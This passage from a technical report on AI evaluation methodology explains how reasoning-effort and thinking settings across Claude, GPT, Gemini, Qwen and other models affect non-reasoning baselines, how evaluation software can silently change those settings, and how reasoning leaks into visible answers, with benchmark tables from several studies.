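The effort setting affects the visible answer differently across models. It barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies. On Claude Opus 5, it changes the amount of thinking, but lowering it does not reliably shorten the answer. For questions without tools, comparing two effort levels on these models may therefore isolate reasoning better than Anthropic's general description of effort suggests.

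Anthropic has gradually removed the option to disable thinking from its Opus models. Claude Opus 4.8 thinks only if the request turns thinking on. Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, 2026 according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, thinks by default, and users can disable thinking only at high effort or below. Claude Opus 5.5 rejects every request to disable thinking, as the Fable and Mythos models always have.

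Haiku 5.5 has the same restriction as Opus 5. On both models, evaluators can compare thinking on and off at the same effort level for low, medium and high, but not for xhigh or max, where thinking can't be turned off. Comparing thinking at max with no thinking at high would mix the gain from reasoning with any other effect of the extra effort. Claude Sonnet 5 can be run with thinking off at every level, so evaluators can test both conditions at max.

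#### Thinking that is "always on"

Anthropic describes adaptive thinking as "always on" for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Users cannot turn this mode off, but at low effort the model can still skip thinking on simple tasks. According to a July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude may also do so at medium effort, and xhigh and max are the only levels at which it always thinks.

In a low-effort run, one of these models can therefore skip reasoning on the easy questions and still use some on the hard ones. This makes the run a weak substitute for a non-reasoning baseline, because reasoning probably helps most on the hard questions.

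Evaluators can also try to suppress thinking through the prompt. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests adding "Answer directly without deliberating." to a message, but warns that results can depend on the exact wording. In a newer version, Anthropic adds that this sentence does not reliably reduce thinking on Haiku 5.5 and recommends lowering the effort level first.

Claude Fable 5 rejects requests to disable thinking, but there may be another way around this restriction. Like some other Claude models, it lets a request force it to begin with a tool call, and Anthropic says that the response then contains no thinking block. In principle, an evaluator could define a tool whose only input is the final answer and force the model to call it. The model might still write some working into that input unless the tool accepts only a number or a letter. This method won't work on Fable 5.1, Fable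 5.2 or Opus 5.5, which do not support forced tool calls.

#### The partial off switch on Claude Sonnet 5.5

Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects the ordinary off setting at every effort level. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, it is the only model that accepts the alternative "between_tools", which stops it from thinking before it responds. On a test without tools, the response then contains only text, so the setting should work as a non-reasoning baseline.

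On a test with tools, the model still writes short progress updates between tool calls. In a two-sentence example from Anthropic's guide, the model reports that it has confirmed the cause of a bug and is about to edit a file. Such updates can contain a little reasoning, so the test score is not strictly a score without reasoning.

#### Side effects of switching thinking off

Switching thinking off can lower a Claude model's score for reasons largely unrelated to the questions' difficulty. Without thinking, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, so the tool may never run, or leaves internal formatting tags in its answer. Haiku 5.5 can skip a necessary tool call if the request also asks for JSON output. An automatic scorer might count any of these errors as a failure to solve the task, which would make the gain from reasoning look larger. An evaluator should read some of the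 failed baseline answers before attributing the failures to a lack of reasoning.

A baseline with visible chain of thought may run into refusals. On Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and several other Claude models, Anthropic may refuse a request that tries to make the model reveal its internal reasoning in the answer. A request for ordinary step-by-step working may be fine, but evaluators who use this baseline should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

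### Google

Google first let developers control reasoning with a thinking budget, a number of tokens they can set in a request to a Gemini 2.5 model. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts a budget of 0, which turns thinking off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro does not.

Google moved to named thinking levels with Gemini 3 in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro launched with two levels, low and high, and no way to turn thinking off. Gemini 3 Flash, released the next month, also had a minimal level, but Google warned that this level might not stop the model from thinking. As with GPT-5, the vendor doesn't guarantee that the lowest level of these models turns reasoning off, so evaluators who label it "no reasoning" are making an assumption.

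Google also accepts requests written for OpenAI's interface and translates the effort level into its own settings. In *reasoning_effort*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Gemini 3 Flash Preview rejected "minimal" in such a request, although Google's documentation included it. The error message listed "high", "low", "medium" and "none" as valid. This is a single report about a preview model, and Google may have fixed the problem since. But it shows that a vendor may accept "none" for a model whose own lowest level does not guarantee that it won't reason.

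### Other developers

The other large developers differed in how they offered reasoning in 2025. xAI's Grok 4 always reasoned. Mistral sold its Magistral reasoning models separately from its general ones, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking as a separate model from Kimi K2. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 was a hybrid model that let users turn reasoning on or off. DeepSeek began the year with a separate reasoning model, R1, and in August combined both modes in one hybrid model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

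Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3 as a hybrid in April 2025, then in July began training separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions because it believed this would improve quality. It has since returned to hybrids, including the Qwen3.6-27B model that *SyntaxBench* tested.

The names of these products can mislead an evaluator who wants to keep the weights fixed. xAI offered Grok 4 Fast, from September 2025, under separate reasoning and non-reasoning model names, but both used the same weights, so they allow a same-model comparison. Qwen's July models also came in pairs with almost identical names, but the two models in each pair had different weights, so comparing them does not keep the model fixed.

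### How effort control works

On many models, an effort level is an instruction that the model has learned to follow. Anthropic inserts the level into the prompt, according to *Steering thinking*. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".

The method is easier to see in gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. A developer sets the reasoning level by writing "Reasoning: low", "Reasoning: medium" or "Reasoning: high" in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. OpenAI trained the models to produce longer reasoning, on average, at higher levels. No level turns reasoning off, so gpt-oss is always-on in the sense used here.

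The level is an instruction to the model, so it shifts only the average amount of reasoning. Runs at "low" on different benchmarks can therefore contain very different amounts of reasoning.

A token budget can be a hard limit. In Qwen3, the software counts the reasoning tokens and interrupts the model when it reaches the budget. The software then inserts a statement that time is limited and the model must answer now, closes the reasoning stage, and lets the model write its answer from the unfinished reasoning. The Qwen team reported that the model could do this without being specifically trained to. To switch reasoning off, the software inserts an empty reasoning stage, so the model goes straight to its answer.

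Anthropic has moved away from reasoning token budgets. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 accept them, though Anthropic has deprecated them on 4.6, and Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject them. The remaining hard limit on Claude and GPT models is a cap on total output, which includes both the reasoning and the answer.

That cap makes a poor baseline because, as OpenAI warns, a model can reach it before writing any visible text. The score would then measure how often the model hit the cap, a problem similar to the one in Su and colleagues' capped runs.

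### Do equal names mean equal amounts of reasoning?

Even within one company, the same level can mean different amounts of reasoning on different models. Anthropic says it calibrated the levels of Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, and that Sonnet 5 at medium effort is comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. OpenAI advises customers moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 to test their current level and the one below it. In an example from the GPT-5.1 launch, with both models at medium, GPT-5 used about 250 tokens on a simple programming question and GPT-5.1 used about 50.

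Settings with the same name also control different things at different companies. OpenAI's effort setting guides how much the model reasons, and a separate verbosity setting controls how detailed the answer is. Anthropic's effort setting covers reasoning, answer detail and tool calls. Raising effort from low to high can therefore change more of the response on a Claude model than on a GPT model.

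Default settings also differ between vendors. Most Claude models default to high effort and most of OpenAI's recent models to medium, so comparing two models at their defaults often means comparing different named levels. This may still be a fair comparison of what customers get if they change nothing.

Within one model, a higher effort setting should produce more reasoning on average, though not on every question. Between vendors, the off settings are the most similar, since OpenAI's "none" and Anthropic's "disabled" both turn off the reasoning stage. GPT-5.6 at "none" and Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking disabled are therefore better matched than the same two models at low effort. The match is still imperfect because the Claude run also has an effort level, which defaults to high.

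The lowest reasoning setting for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is low, but neither company says how much reasoning it involves. An evaluator can fairly compare the models' scores at low as a comparison of products customers can buy. But if one model gains more between low and max, that may be because it reasoned less at low.

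## How can an evaluator tell which setting the model ran at?

An evaluator can check which setting the model ran at by comparing the setting in the request with the reasoning tokens in the response. The script alone is weak evidence, because a request usually passes from the script through evaluation software, and often a hosting service, before it reaches the vendor's servers. Any of these steps can drop the reasoning setting, change it or fill in a default. Many of these changes cause no error, so the evaluator still gets a full set of scores, but with the baseline mislabeled.

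### Requests that leave the setting out

The default thinking setting can differ between versions of a model. Anthropic says that a request without a thinking field runs without thinking on Claude Opus 4.8 but with adaptive thinking on Claude Opus 5. If an evaluator built a non-reasoning baseline on Opus 4.8 by omitting the field, then changed only the model name to test Opus 5, both conditions would include reasoning. The measured gain would shrink, perhaps to nothing, and Opus 5 might seem not to need reasoning. The evaluator would get no warning, whereas a request to disable thinking on Opus 5 at an effort level that doesn't allow it fails with an error.

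Looking up the default does not always help, because published sources disagree. For GPT-5.1, UK AISI's manual for Inspect, its evaluation software, lists the default effort as "medium". OpenAI's launch post, its reference page for the model (*GPT-5.1*), and Microsoft's reference page all give the default as "none". OpenAI's own pages are better evidence, and Inspect's entry is probably a mistake, perhaps carried over from GPT-5, whose default was "medium".

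The mistake matters because Inspect sends no effort setting unless the evaluator chooses one. An evaluator who trusted the manual could run GPT-5.1 at its default, label the run "medium" and compare it with a run set to "none". Both runs would use the same setting, so the measured gain would be close to zero.

### Settings that software drops or translates

Some programs discard the setting before the request reaches any vendor. Vercel's AI SDK, a library for calling models, accepted an instruction to disable thinking on Claude models but removed it from the outgoing request. According to the release notes in NewReleases' *github vercel/ai @ai-sdk/anthropic@4.0.8*, this left thinking on for models that think by default, such as Claude Sonnet 5, and the thinking could use up a small output limit entirely. Version 4.0.8 fixed this.

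A user of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, described a similar problem in *BYOK does not send the "reasoning_effort" parameter for GPT-5.6 models*. When the user set up their own OpenAI key and a custom address for requests, the editor let them choose an effort level for GPT-5.6 but never sent it. The user found this by capturing the requests on their way to OpenAI. GPT-5.6 defaults to medium effort when a request doesn't specify a level, so someone who selected max was probably getting medium.

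Evaluation software can also change a setting on purpose. Inspect accepts the same seven effort names for every model, from none to max, and converts each into the nearest setting it can send. The table shows some conversions that matter for a baseline, as UK AISI describes them.

| Effort requested in Inspect | Model or hosting service | What happens |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | Groq, Ollama, SageMaker, SambaNova, Together AI | Inspect sends no effort setting, so a model that reasons by default keeps reasoning |
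| None | Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models | Inspect leaves out the thinking field, and the model reasons |
| None | Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | Thinking stays on, and Inspect logs a warning |
| Minimal | Claude 3.7 to 4.5, Gemini 2.5 | Inspect sets a reasoning budget of 2,048 tokens |
| Minimal | Claude 4.6 and later | Inspect sends low |
| Minimal or low | Mistral Medium 3.5, Mistral Small 4 | Inspect sends high, the only level with reasoning |
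| Low | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Inspect sends low, but DeepSeek runs the request at high |

These conversions keep an evaluation from crashing, but they can also hide that the model did not run at the requested setting. A direct request to disable thinking on Claude Fable 5 returns an error, so the evaluator learns that the baseline does not exist. Through Inspect, the same request succeeds, but the model still reasons. On Together AI, an evaluator can get a non-reasoning baseline for a hybrid model by using the separate on/off field.

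The word "minimal" is also unreliable. A budget of 2,048 tokens is 16 times the minimum that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts, and more than twice what Gemini 2.5 Flash used on the quadratic equation in Google's example. On Mistral's two models, requesting minimal reasoning produces the highest level the model offers.

OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many vendors' models, has its own conversion. For models that need a token budget, it calculates one from the limit on total output:

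budget = output limit × share for the effort level

The reasoning budget is 10% of the output limit for minimal and 80% for high, but it can't go below 1,024 tokens or above 128,000. With an output limit of 64,000 tokens, minimal allows 6,400 tokens of reasoning. With a limit of 10,000, it allows the minimum of 1,024. Two evaluators could therefore both report "minimal" for the same model when one had allowed about six times as much reasoning as the other.

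The setting a model ran at can also depend on the version of the evaluation software. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Inspect began applying the effort setting for Claude 4.6 and later models on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, in version 0.3.253 of August 8, 2026. Scores labelled with different effort levels in earlier versions may therefore all come from the same setting. Eight days later, version 0.3.259 corrected the reasoning-token counts for Anthropic models that return empty summaries of their thinking. Counts in older logs could be wrong, including those an evaluator would use to check the baseline.

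A setting may still not take effect even when it reaches the vendor. In *Reasoning_effort”: “none" is not being respected (gpt 5.1)*, a user asked GPT-5.1 for eight answers with reasoning effort set to none and a limit of 100 tokens each. All eight came back empty, and OpenAI reported 800 reasoning tokens, so reasoning had used up the limit for every answer. This is one user's report and may describe a temporary fault. In an evaluation, an automatic scorer would have marked all eight answers wrong, making the "non-reasoning" baseline look very poor.

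### Eight models at their weakest accepted settings

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports both the setting requested and the reasoning tokens returned, which few studies do. The benchmark tests whether a model can sort the papers cited in a research survey into categories like those the survey's expert authors chose. Each of eight models did this for 72 surveys, once at the weakest setting it accepted and once at high, with identical prompts.

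The score is the adjusted Rand index, which compares two ways of grouping the same papers. It is 100% when the groups are identical and about 0% when they agree no more than chance.

| Model | Weakest setting accepted | Mean reasoning tokens, weakest | Mean reasoning tokens, high | Change in score at high (points) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 0 | 4,091 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 0 | 2,541 | −0.32 |
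| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Minimal | 2,717 | 7,771 | +2.57 |
| Kimi K3 | Minimal | 1,190 | 4,187 | −1.49 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Minimal | 3,791 | 12,797 | −1.36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Minimal | 10,182 | 10,164 | +2.09 |
| Grok 4 | Minimal | 970 | 924 | −0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Minimal | Not available | Not available | −1.65 |

Three models scored higher at the high setting and five scored lower. This split is weak evidence that reasoning does slightly more harm than good on this task, because the token counts clearly differed between settings for only five of the eight models, and two of those five improved. Only the two GPT models had a baseline without reasoning tokens, and their scores barely changed.

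DeepSeek-V4-Pro used almost the same amount of reasoning at both settings, which fits UK AISI's note that DeepSeek runs low-effort requests at high effort. Its score still rose by 2.09 points, probably because of run-to-run variation, and only Gemini's change was larger. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning helps models organise papers, but it is good evidence that settings with different names don't always produce different amounts of reasoning.

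Zhang and colleagues draw a similar lesson and compare each model only with itself, because "high" meant 924 tokens on Grok 4 and 12,797 on Qwen3.8-Max. Their claim that their settings never switch reasoning off is slightly too strong, since both GPT models returned zero reasoning tokens at "none". They also call "high" the highest setting, but Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 have higher ones.

The effect of "minimal" on some of these models is also unclear. Anthropic has no effort level with that name, and UK AISI notes that Google's interface rejects it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests still succeeded, so they may have gone through a service that translated or ignored the setting.

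In an earlier pair of runs, Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with and without a thinking flag, but the comparison failed because the two sets of outputs were byte-for-byte identical on all 72 surveys. They concluded that the endpoint (the address that receives the requests) had accepted the flag and ignored it. Software handling the requests may also have stored the first set of answers and returned it again. Models normally choose words with some randomness, so two fresh runs at the same setting would usually differ somewhere in 72 long answers.

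The paper also reports different scores for that pair, 29.86% and 28.84%, even though the outputs were identical. At least one score must therefore come from a different run or an error. Zhang and colleagues warn readers not to attribute the difference to reasoning. Without the comparison of outputs, the scores would have suggested that thinking lowered the model's score by one point.

### Explicit high effort against an omitted setting

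According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 defaults to high effort and adaptive thinking, so explicitly requesting high effort should change nothing. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) tested this on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, which took place after the model's training data ended. On July 18, 2026, Moon sent each problem to Sonnet 5 five times with explicit high effort and five times with effort omitted, and fixed the analysis plan before looking at the results. Moon's cost figures include every call, even those that produced a wrong answer or none.

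| | Explicit high | Effort omitted | Difference (95% interval) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Correct answers | 139 of 150 | 137 of 150 | +1.33 points (−2.67 to +4.67) |
| Mean cost per call | $0.0803 | $0.0700 | +$0.0103 (+$0.0020 to +$0.0197) |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.0867 | $0.0766 | No interval calculated |
| Calls with reasoning tokens | 141 of 150 | 140 of 150 | No interval calculated |
| Median reasoning tokens in those calls | 3,359 | 3,133.5 | No interval calculated |

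Moon found no clear difference in accuracy, although the interval includes gains of up to 4.67 points. Both versions got more than 90% of the answers right, so there was little room for improvement. However, the explicit requests cost about 15% more on average, and the interval for that difference excludes zero.

This is weak evidence that an explicit "high" makes Sonnet 5 reason a little more than the default does. The median costs were almost equal, at 4.2 and 4.1 cents, so the difference came mainly from a few expensive calls. On problem 11, one explicit-high call cost 39 cents and reached the right answer, while all five calls with effort omitted cost less than a tenth of a cent and were wrong. That one call accounts for about a quarter of the difference in mean cost. Moon also put the explicit request first in every pair, so the order or a temporary change in the service could have contributed.

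The result is more useful as a warning about omitted settings. An evaluator who mistook the run with the omitted setting for a non-reasoning baseline would have measured a reasoning gain of 1.33 points. Reasoning would have seemed to add almost nothing, but the model had reasoned in 93% of the baseline calls.

Moon also ran two other models once per problem without setting effort. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of the 30 at an average of 2.3 cents per call, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents. Terra defaults to medium effort and Fable 5 to high, so these figures are not a comparison at equal effort.

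### What a zero token count can prove

Before the main test, Moon collected the vendors' statements about seven models and checked them with 19 short requests, using an easy task about news headlines. Moon counted a statement as verified only if the response directly showed the behaviour, for example by naming the effort level used. Otherwise the statement stayed at "documentation grade", meaning that only the vendor's word supported it.

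| Model | Vendor's statement about an omitted setting | What came back | Moon's grade |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Medium effort | The response named medium | Verified |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive thinking, always on | A thinking block; an error when Moon tried to disable thinking | Verified |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Thinking off | No thinking block, zero thinking tokens | Documentation only |
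| Claude Sonnet 5 | Adaptive thinking | No thinking block, zero thinking tokens | Documentation only |

A model returns zero thinking tokens when thinking is disabled, but it may also return zero with adaptive thinking if the question is easy enough to answer at once. An evaluator therefore can't infer the mode from a zero on an easy question. For example, the responses in the Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 rows looked the same, even though Anthropic describes opposite defaults for these models.

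The size of the problem depends on how often adaptive thinking would produce a zero anyway. Call that probability *z*. If disabled thinking always gives a zero, then:

(chance of a zero with thinking disabled) ÷ (chance of a zero with adaptive thinking) = 1 ÷ *z*

On a very easy question, *z* is close to 1, so the ratio is too, and a zero is almost no evidence of which setting the model ran at. On Moon's AIME problems, 10 of the 150 calls with effort omitted showed no reasoning tokens, so *z* is about 0.07 and a single zero is 15 times as likely with thinking disabled as with adaptive thinking.

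A positive count is simpler to interpret. Sonnet 5 returned reasoning tokens in the other 140 calls, so omitting the setting did not disable thinking in those calls. The results on the competition problems settled this point, which the headline task had left open.

In *TaxoBench*, Zhang and colleagues say in one place that the endpoint gives no count for Sonnet 5, and in another that it gives zero at both settings. Moon did get counts for the same model, so the missing counts may be due to how Zhang and colleagues accessed it. If the zeros were real, the model may not have used thinking on the task. A log needs to record "zero" and "no count" differently, because only a zero is evidence of what the model did.

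### Checks to make before and during a run

An evaluator should save each request exactly as the software sends it, including the thinking and effort fields, along with the version of the evaluation software. The configuration file records only the settings the evaluator intended, which differed from what the software sent in the Vercel and Cursor cases. Setting each field explicitly, where the model accepts it, is also safer than relying on a default.

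The log should also record the name of the model that answered. Moon compared this name with the model requested on every call in the main test and found no mismatches, but providers do sometimes substitute models. Mistral retired its Magistral models, which always reasoned, and now redirects requests for them to Mistral Medium 3.5 or Small 4, on which reasoning is off by default. An old script that requests a Magistral model without setting a reasoning effort could therefore produce a non-reasoning run.

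In evaluations of hacking skills, the answer may also come from a different model than the one requested. Anthropic offers an optional fallback that sends a request to Opus 4.8 when Opus 5 refuses it on cybersecurity grounds. If the request has no thinking field, Opus 5 would have used adaptive thinking, but Opus 4.8 would probably answer without thinking.

The evaluator should record the number of reasoning tokens for every call, because an average can hide a few baseline calls in which the model reasoned. OpenAI includes this count in the usage data of each response. Checking for visible reasoning is not a substitute, because on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, a thinking block has no text unless the request asks for a summary.

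When the reasoning-token count is missing, an evaluator can roughly judge from the billed output tokens whether the model reasoned. Reasoning counts as output, so a model that answers in a few words without reasoning should use only a few output tokens. In early trials, Moon saw Sonnet 5 at low effort answer two problems from the 2025 competition in about 10 output tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. On two problems from 2026, its answers were just as short but it used 755 and 1,627 output tokens, so most of that output must have been reasoning.

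The evaluator should try both settings on hard questions before starting the main run. The user who reported Google's handling of effort names in *reasoning_effort* tested each level by asking for 2 + 2 and printed only the answer. That test showed which names the service accepted, but not whether the model reasoned.

A better test uses several hard questions like those in the benchmark. If the settings work, the baseline returns zero reasoning tokens every time and the reasoning condition returns many on most questions. One question is too few because a model can skip reasoning even on a hard problem. Sonnet 5 probably did this in its five cheap wrong answers to problem 11, which could account for half of the ten calls without reasoning tokens. Repeating such a question would give the same misleading zero each time, so using different questions is more informative.

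## Does a model stop reasoning when its reasoning is switched off or turned down?

When reasoning is switched off, many models work through the problem in the visible answer instead, which researchers call leakage. The response still shows zero reasoning tokens, so an evaluator can detect leakage only by examining the answers. Turning reasoning down doesn't stop it, but the model usually finishes sooner.

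### What leakage looks like

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* gives an example from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition (AIME24). With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B left its reasoning stage empty but still worked through the problem in numbered steps, stopped to write "Wait — this is not correct", and ended with the wrong answer, 51. It reached the right answer, 113, with reasoning on.

The study ran Qwen3-8B in both modes on AIME24, MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). It compared the results with those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size from the previous generation that has no reasoning stage. It also counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which suggest that a model is reconsidering its work. Each count below is the total across all answers to one test.

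| Test | Model | Accuracy | Mean output (tokens) | "Wait" and similar words |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 92.82% | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 82.90% | 958 | 646 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.94% | 703 | 0 |
| AIME24 | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 63.33% | 11,395 | 12,184 |
| AIME24 | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 24.00% | 4,062 | 184 |
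| AIME24 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.67% | 1,729 | 0 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 59.14% | 7,451 | 66,152 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 47.93% | 1,365 | 616 |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.15% | 775 | 0 |

Switching reasoning off shortened the output by 64% to 82% and removed more than 98% of the "wait" words. But the answers were still longer than the older model's, and more than twice as long on AIME24. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged answers from three sizes of Qwen3. It found "implicit reasoning", meaning that the reasoning stage was empty but the visible answer contained working, in 92% to 100% of the answers written with reasoning off.

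That last figure is less striking than it sounds because, in the example the study prints, the prompt asks the model to reason step by step. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct probably showed its working too, since 703 tokens is far too long for a bare answer to a mathematics problem, but the judge's published verdicts don't cover that model. The table is therefore better read as a comparison of different amounts of working than as a comparison between reasoning and no reasoning.

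Other studies use baselines that include visible reasoning, even though their names suggest otherwise. The "NoThinking" prompt in *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) fills the reasoning stage with a prewritten sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", but also tells the model to reason step by step, so a gain over this baseline is a gain over visible chain of thought.

### How much of the gain does leakage hide?

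The formula for splitting a gain, introduced with the comparison conditions above, gives these results for Qwen3-8B, in percentage points:

| Test | Reasoning on minus off, same model | Reasoning off minus Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Total gain over Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| MATH500 | 9.92 | 22.96 | 32.88 |
| AIME24 | 39.33 | 17.33 | 56.66 |
| GPQA | 11.21 | 17.78 | 28.99 |

On MATH500, the gain over the older model is more than three times the gain over Qwen3-8B's own off mode. We can't attribute the whole middle column to leakage, because Qwen3-8B is a newer model with different training and might give better answers even if it wrote no working.

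The older model's scores are also uncertain. Elsewhere, *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 75.42% on MATH500, which would reduce the difference on that benchmark from 22.96 to 7.48 points. It also gives the model 13.33% on AIME24 and 31.01% on GPQA, which would reduce the differences there to 10.67 and 16.92 points.

The study's better-controlled comparison removes the difference in model generation by training three models from the same Qwen2.5-7B base on 80,000 examples each: one on reasoning only, one on direct answers only, and one on a mixture of the two. On MATH500, the mixed model scored 86.12% with reasoning on and 77.42% with it off, and the direct-answer model scored 53.10%. The mixed model with reasoning on therefore scored 33.02 points higher than the direct-answer model. Of that gain, 8.70 points come from switching reasoning on and 24.32 from the difference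 between the mixed model's off mode and the direct-answer model.

Leakage probably explains much of those 24.32 points. With reasoning off, the mixed model wrote 2,971 tokens per answer, compared with 430 for the direct-answer model, and it used "wait" and similar words 64,622 times. But the direct-answer model was also a weak baseline. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored about 22 points higher than it in the same study, so using that model as the baseline would leave only about 2 of the 24.32 points. For AIME24, the study reports both 5% and 23.3% for what appears to be the same mixed model with reasoning off, so the effects of leakage and the weak baseline can't be reliably separated.

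Developers can reduce leakage through training. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* shortened answers in the off mode by using more training examples and by teaching the model to reason before teaching it to switch modes. On MATH500, this cut the mean answer from 1,086 to 585 tokens with almost no change in accuracy. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it halved the length of answers, but accuracy fell from 80.97% to 60.61%. The leaked reasoning seems to have helped accuracy much more on the MMLU questions than on MATH500.

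A separate direct-answer model can also leak reasoning into its answers. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on AIME24 alongside Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which Alibaba released as a non-thinking model.

| Model | Accuracy on AIME24 | Mean output (tokens) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 68.00% | 16,466 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 23.33% | 12,506 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.33% | 9,932 |

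The gain from reasoning is 44.67 points over the model's own off mode and 4.67 over the "non-thinking" sibling. The two models had different later training, so the cause of the difference can't be determined from the scores alone. But the sibling writes nearly 10,000 tokens per answer, which is extended reasoning despite the label, and an evaluator who used it as a non-reasoning baseline would conclude that reasoning hardly matters.

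### Which questions cause leakage?

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models. They switched reasoning off in GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3, and set Gemini 3 Flash to minimal, its lowest level. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the text before each answer contained an actual step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Restating the question didn't count. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5.5 98.8% of the time.

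| Type of question | Answers with visible inference, reasoning off | The same, when also told to answer without any reasoning |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple-choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.69% | 62.00% |

The off switch therefore works almost completely on yes-or-no questions and hardly at all on open-ended mathematics. Subject explains part of this difference, because the open-ended questions were all mathematical. To separate the effects of format and subject, Lei and colleagues rewrote the same numerical questions in all three formats for Qwen3-32B. Visible inference appeared in 36.90% of answers to the yes-or-no version, 86.95% for multiple choice and 90.14% for the open-ended version, so format matters. Subject also matters. On ordinary four-option questions, the same model showed its inference in 4.1% of humanities answers and 59.7%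 of science and mathematics answers.

Leakage rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define leakage differently. Wang and colleagues count phrases that narrate the process, such as "let me check", so an answer that opens with one counts as leakage even if a list follows. They might not count a calculation written without narration, but Lei and colleagues would. Counting "wait" words is cruder still, since Qwen3-8B used very few of them with reasoning off and still showed its working.

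### Does leakage spoil the baseline?

Whether leakage (step-by-step working that appears with reasoning off) matters depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluator measuring how much any step-by-step working helps will underestimate the gain, because the baseline already includes some of that working. Leakage isn't a problem when measuring what users gain by turning reasoning on, because users who leave it off get the leaked working too. On MATH500, turning reasoning on gains a Qwen3-8B user 9.92 points for about 3,400 extra tokens per question, regardless of how the model wrote its shorter answers.

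Reasoning that leaks into a model's answers when its reasoning stage is off complicates comparisons between versions of the model. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with its reasoning stage off and rewarded correct answers. With reasoning still off, its score on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, while its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and used "wait" and similar phrases ten times as often. The original model scored 74% with reasoning on. If that score is used for both comparisons, the gain from reasoning would fall from 57 points before the training to 31 after it, even though the reasoning mode had not become any worse.

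Much of that improvement seems to be reasoning that moved into the answer. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, tested this by changing the internal activity of similar models as the models generated text. They measured the average difference in a model's activity between its reasoning and non-reasoning modes. Then, in nine versions trained with reasoning off, they subtracted the shift towards the reasoning mode that training had added. This removed 42% to 79% of the improvement, whereas shifting the activity in a random direction made almost no difference. Liu and Honavar chose versions that had both improved and moved towards the reasoning mode, so the share may be lower for other training runs.

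### Answer-only baselines

An evaluator who wants to know the value of any working at all needs a baseline that forbids it. Asking is the simplest way to do this, but models often ignore the request. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared two versions of an answer-only baseline, both with any reasoning stage off:

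- **Requested.** The prompt asks for the final answer without any working, and the model can write as much as it likes.
- **Forced.** The evaluator starts the reply with the first characters of an answer, and the model can add no more than 16 tokens.

The tests covered 29 models with published weights, of up to 35 billion parameters, on school mathematics (GSM8K), MATH500, and a set of logic and language tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each gain was the model's score when told to think step by step in the visible answer, minus its baseline score.

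When asked for the answer alone, the models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of the questions in both mathematics tests. About two thirds of these long answers contained a real step towards the solution, while some others only restated the question. Even when given a stricter instruction not to show working "under any circumstances", the models wrote long answers a third of the time.

The effect on the measured gain can be large. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points on MATH500 over the requested baseline and 16.0 over the forced one. It had given long answers to 79% of the requested questions. If the long answers score about as well as step-by-step answers and the short ones about as well as forced answers, then:

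gain over the requested baseline ≈ (1 − share of long answers) × gain over the forced baseline

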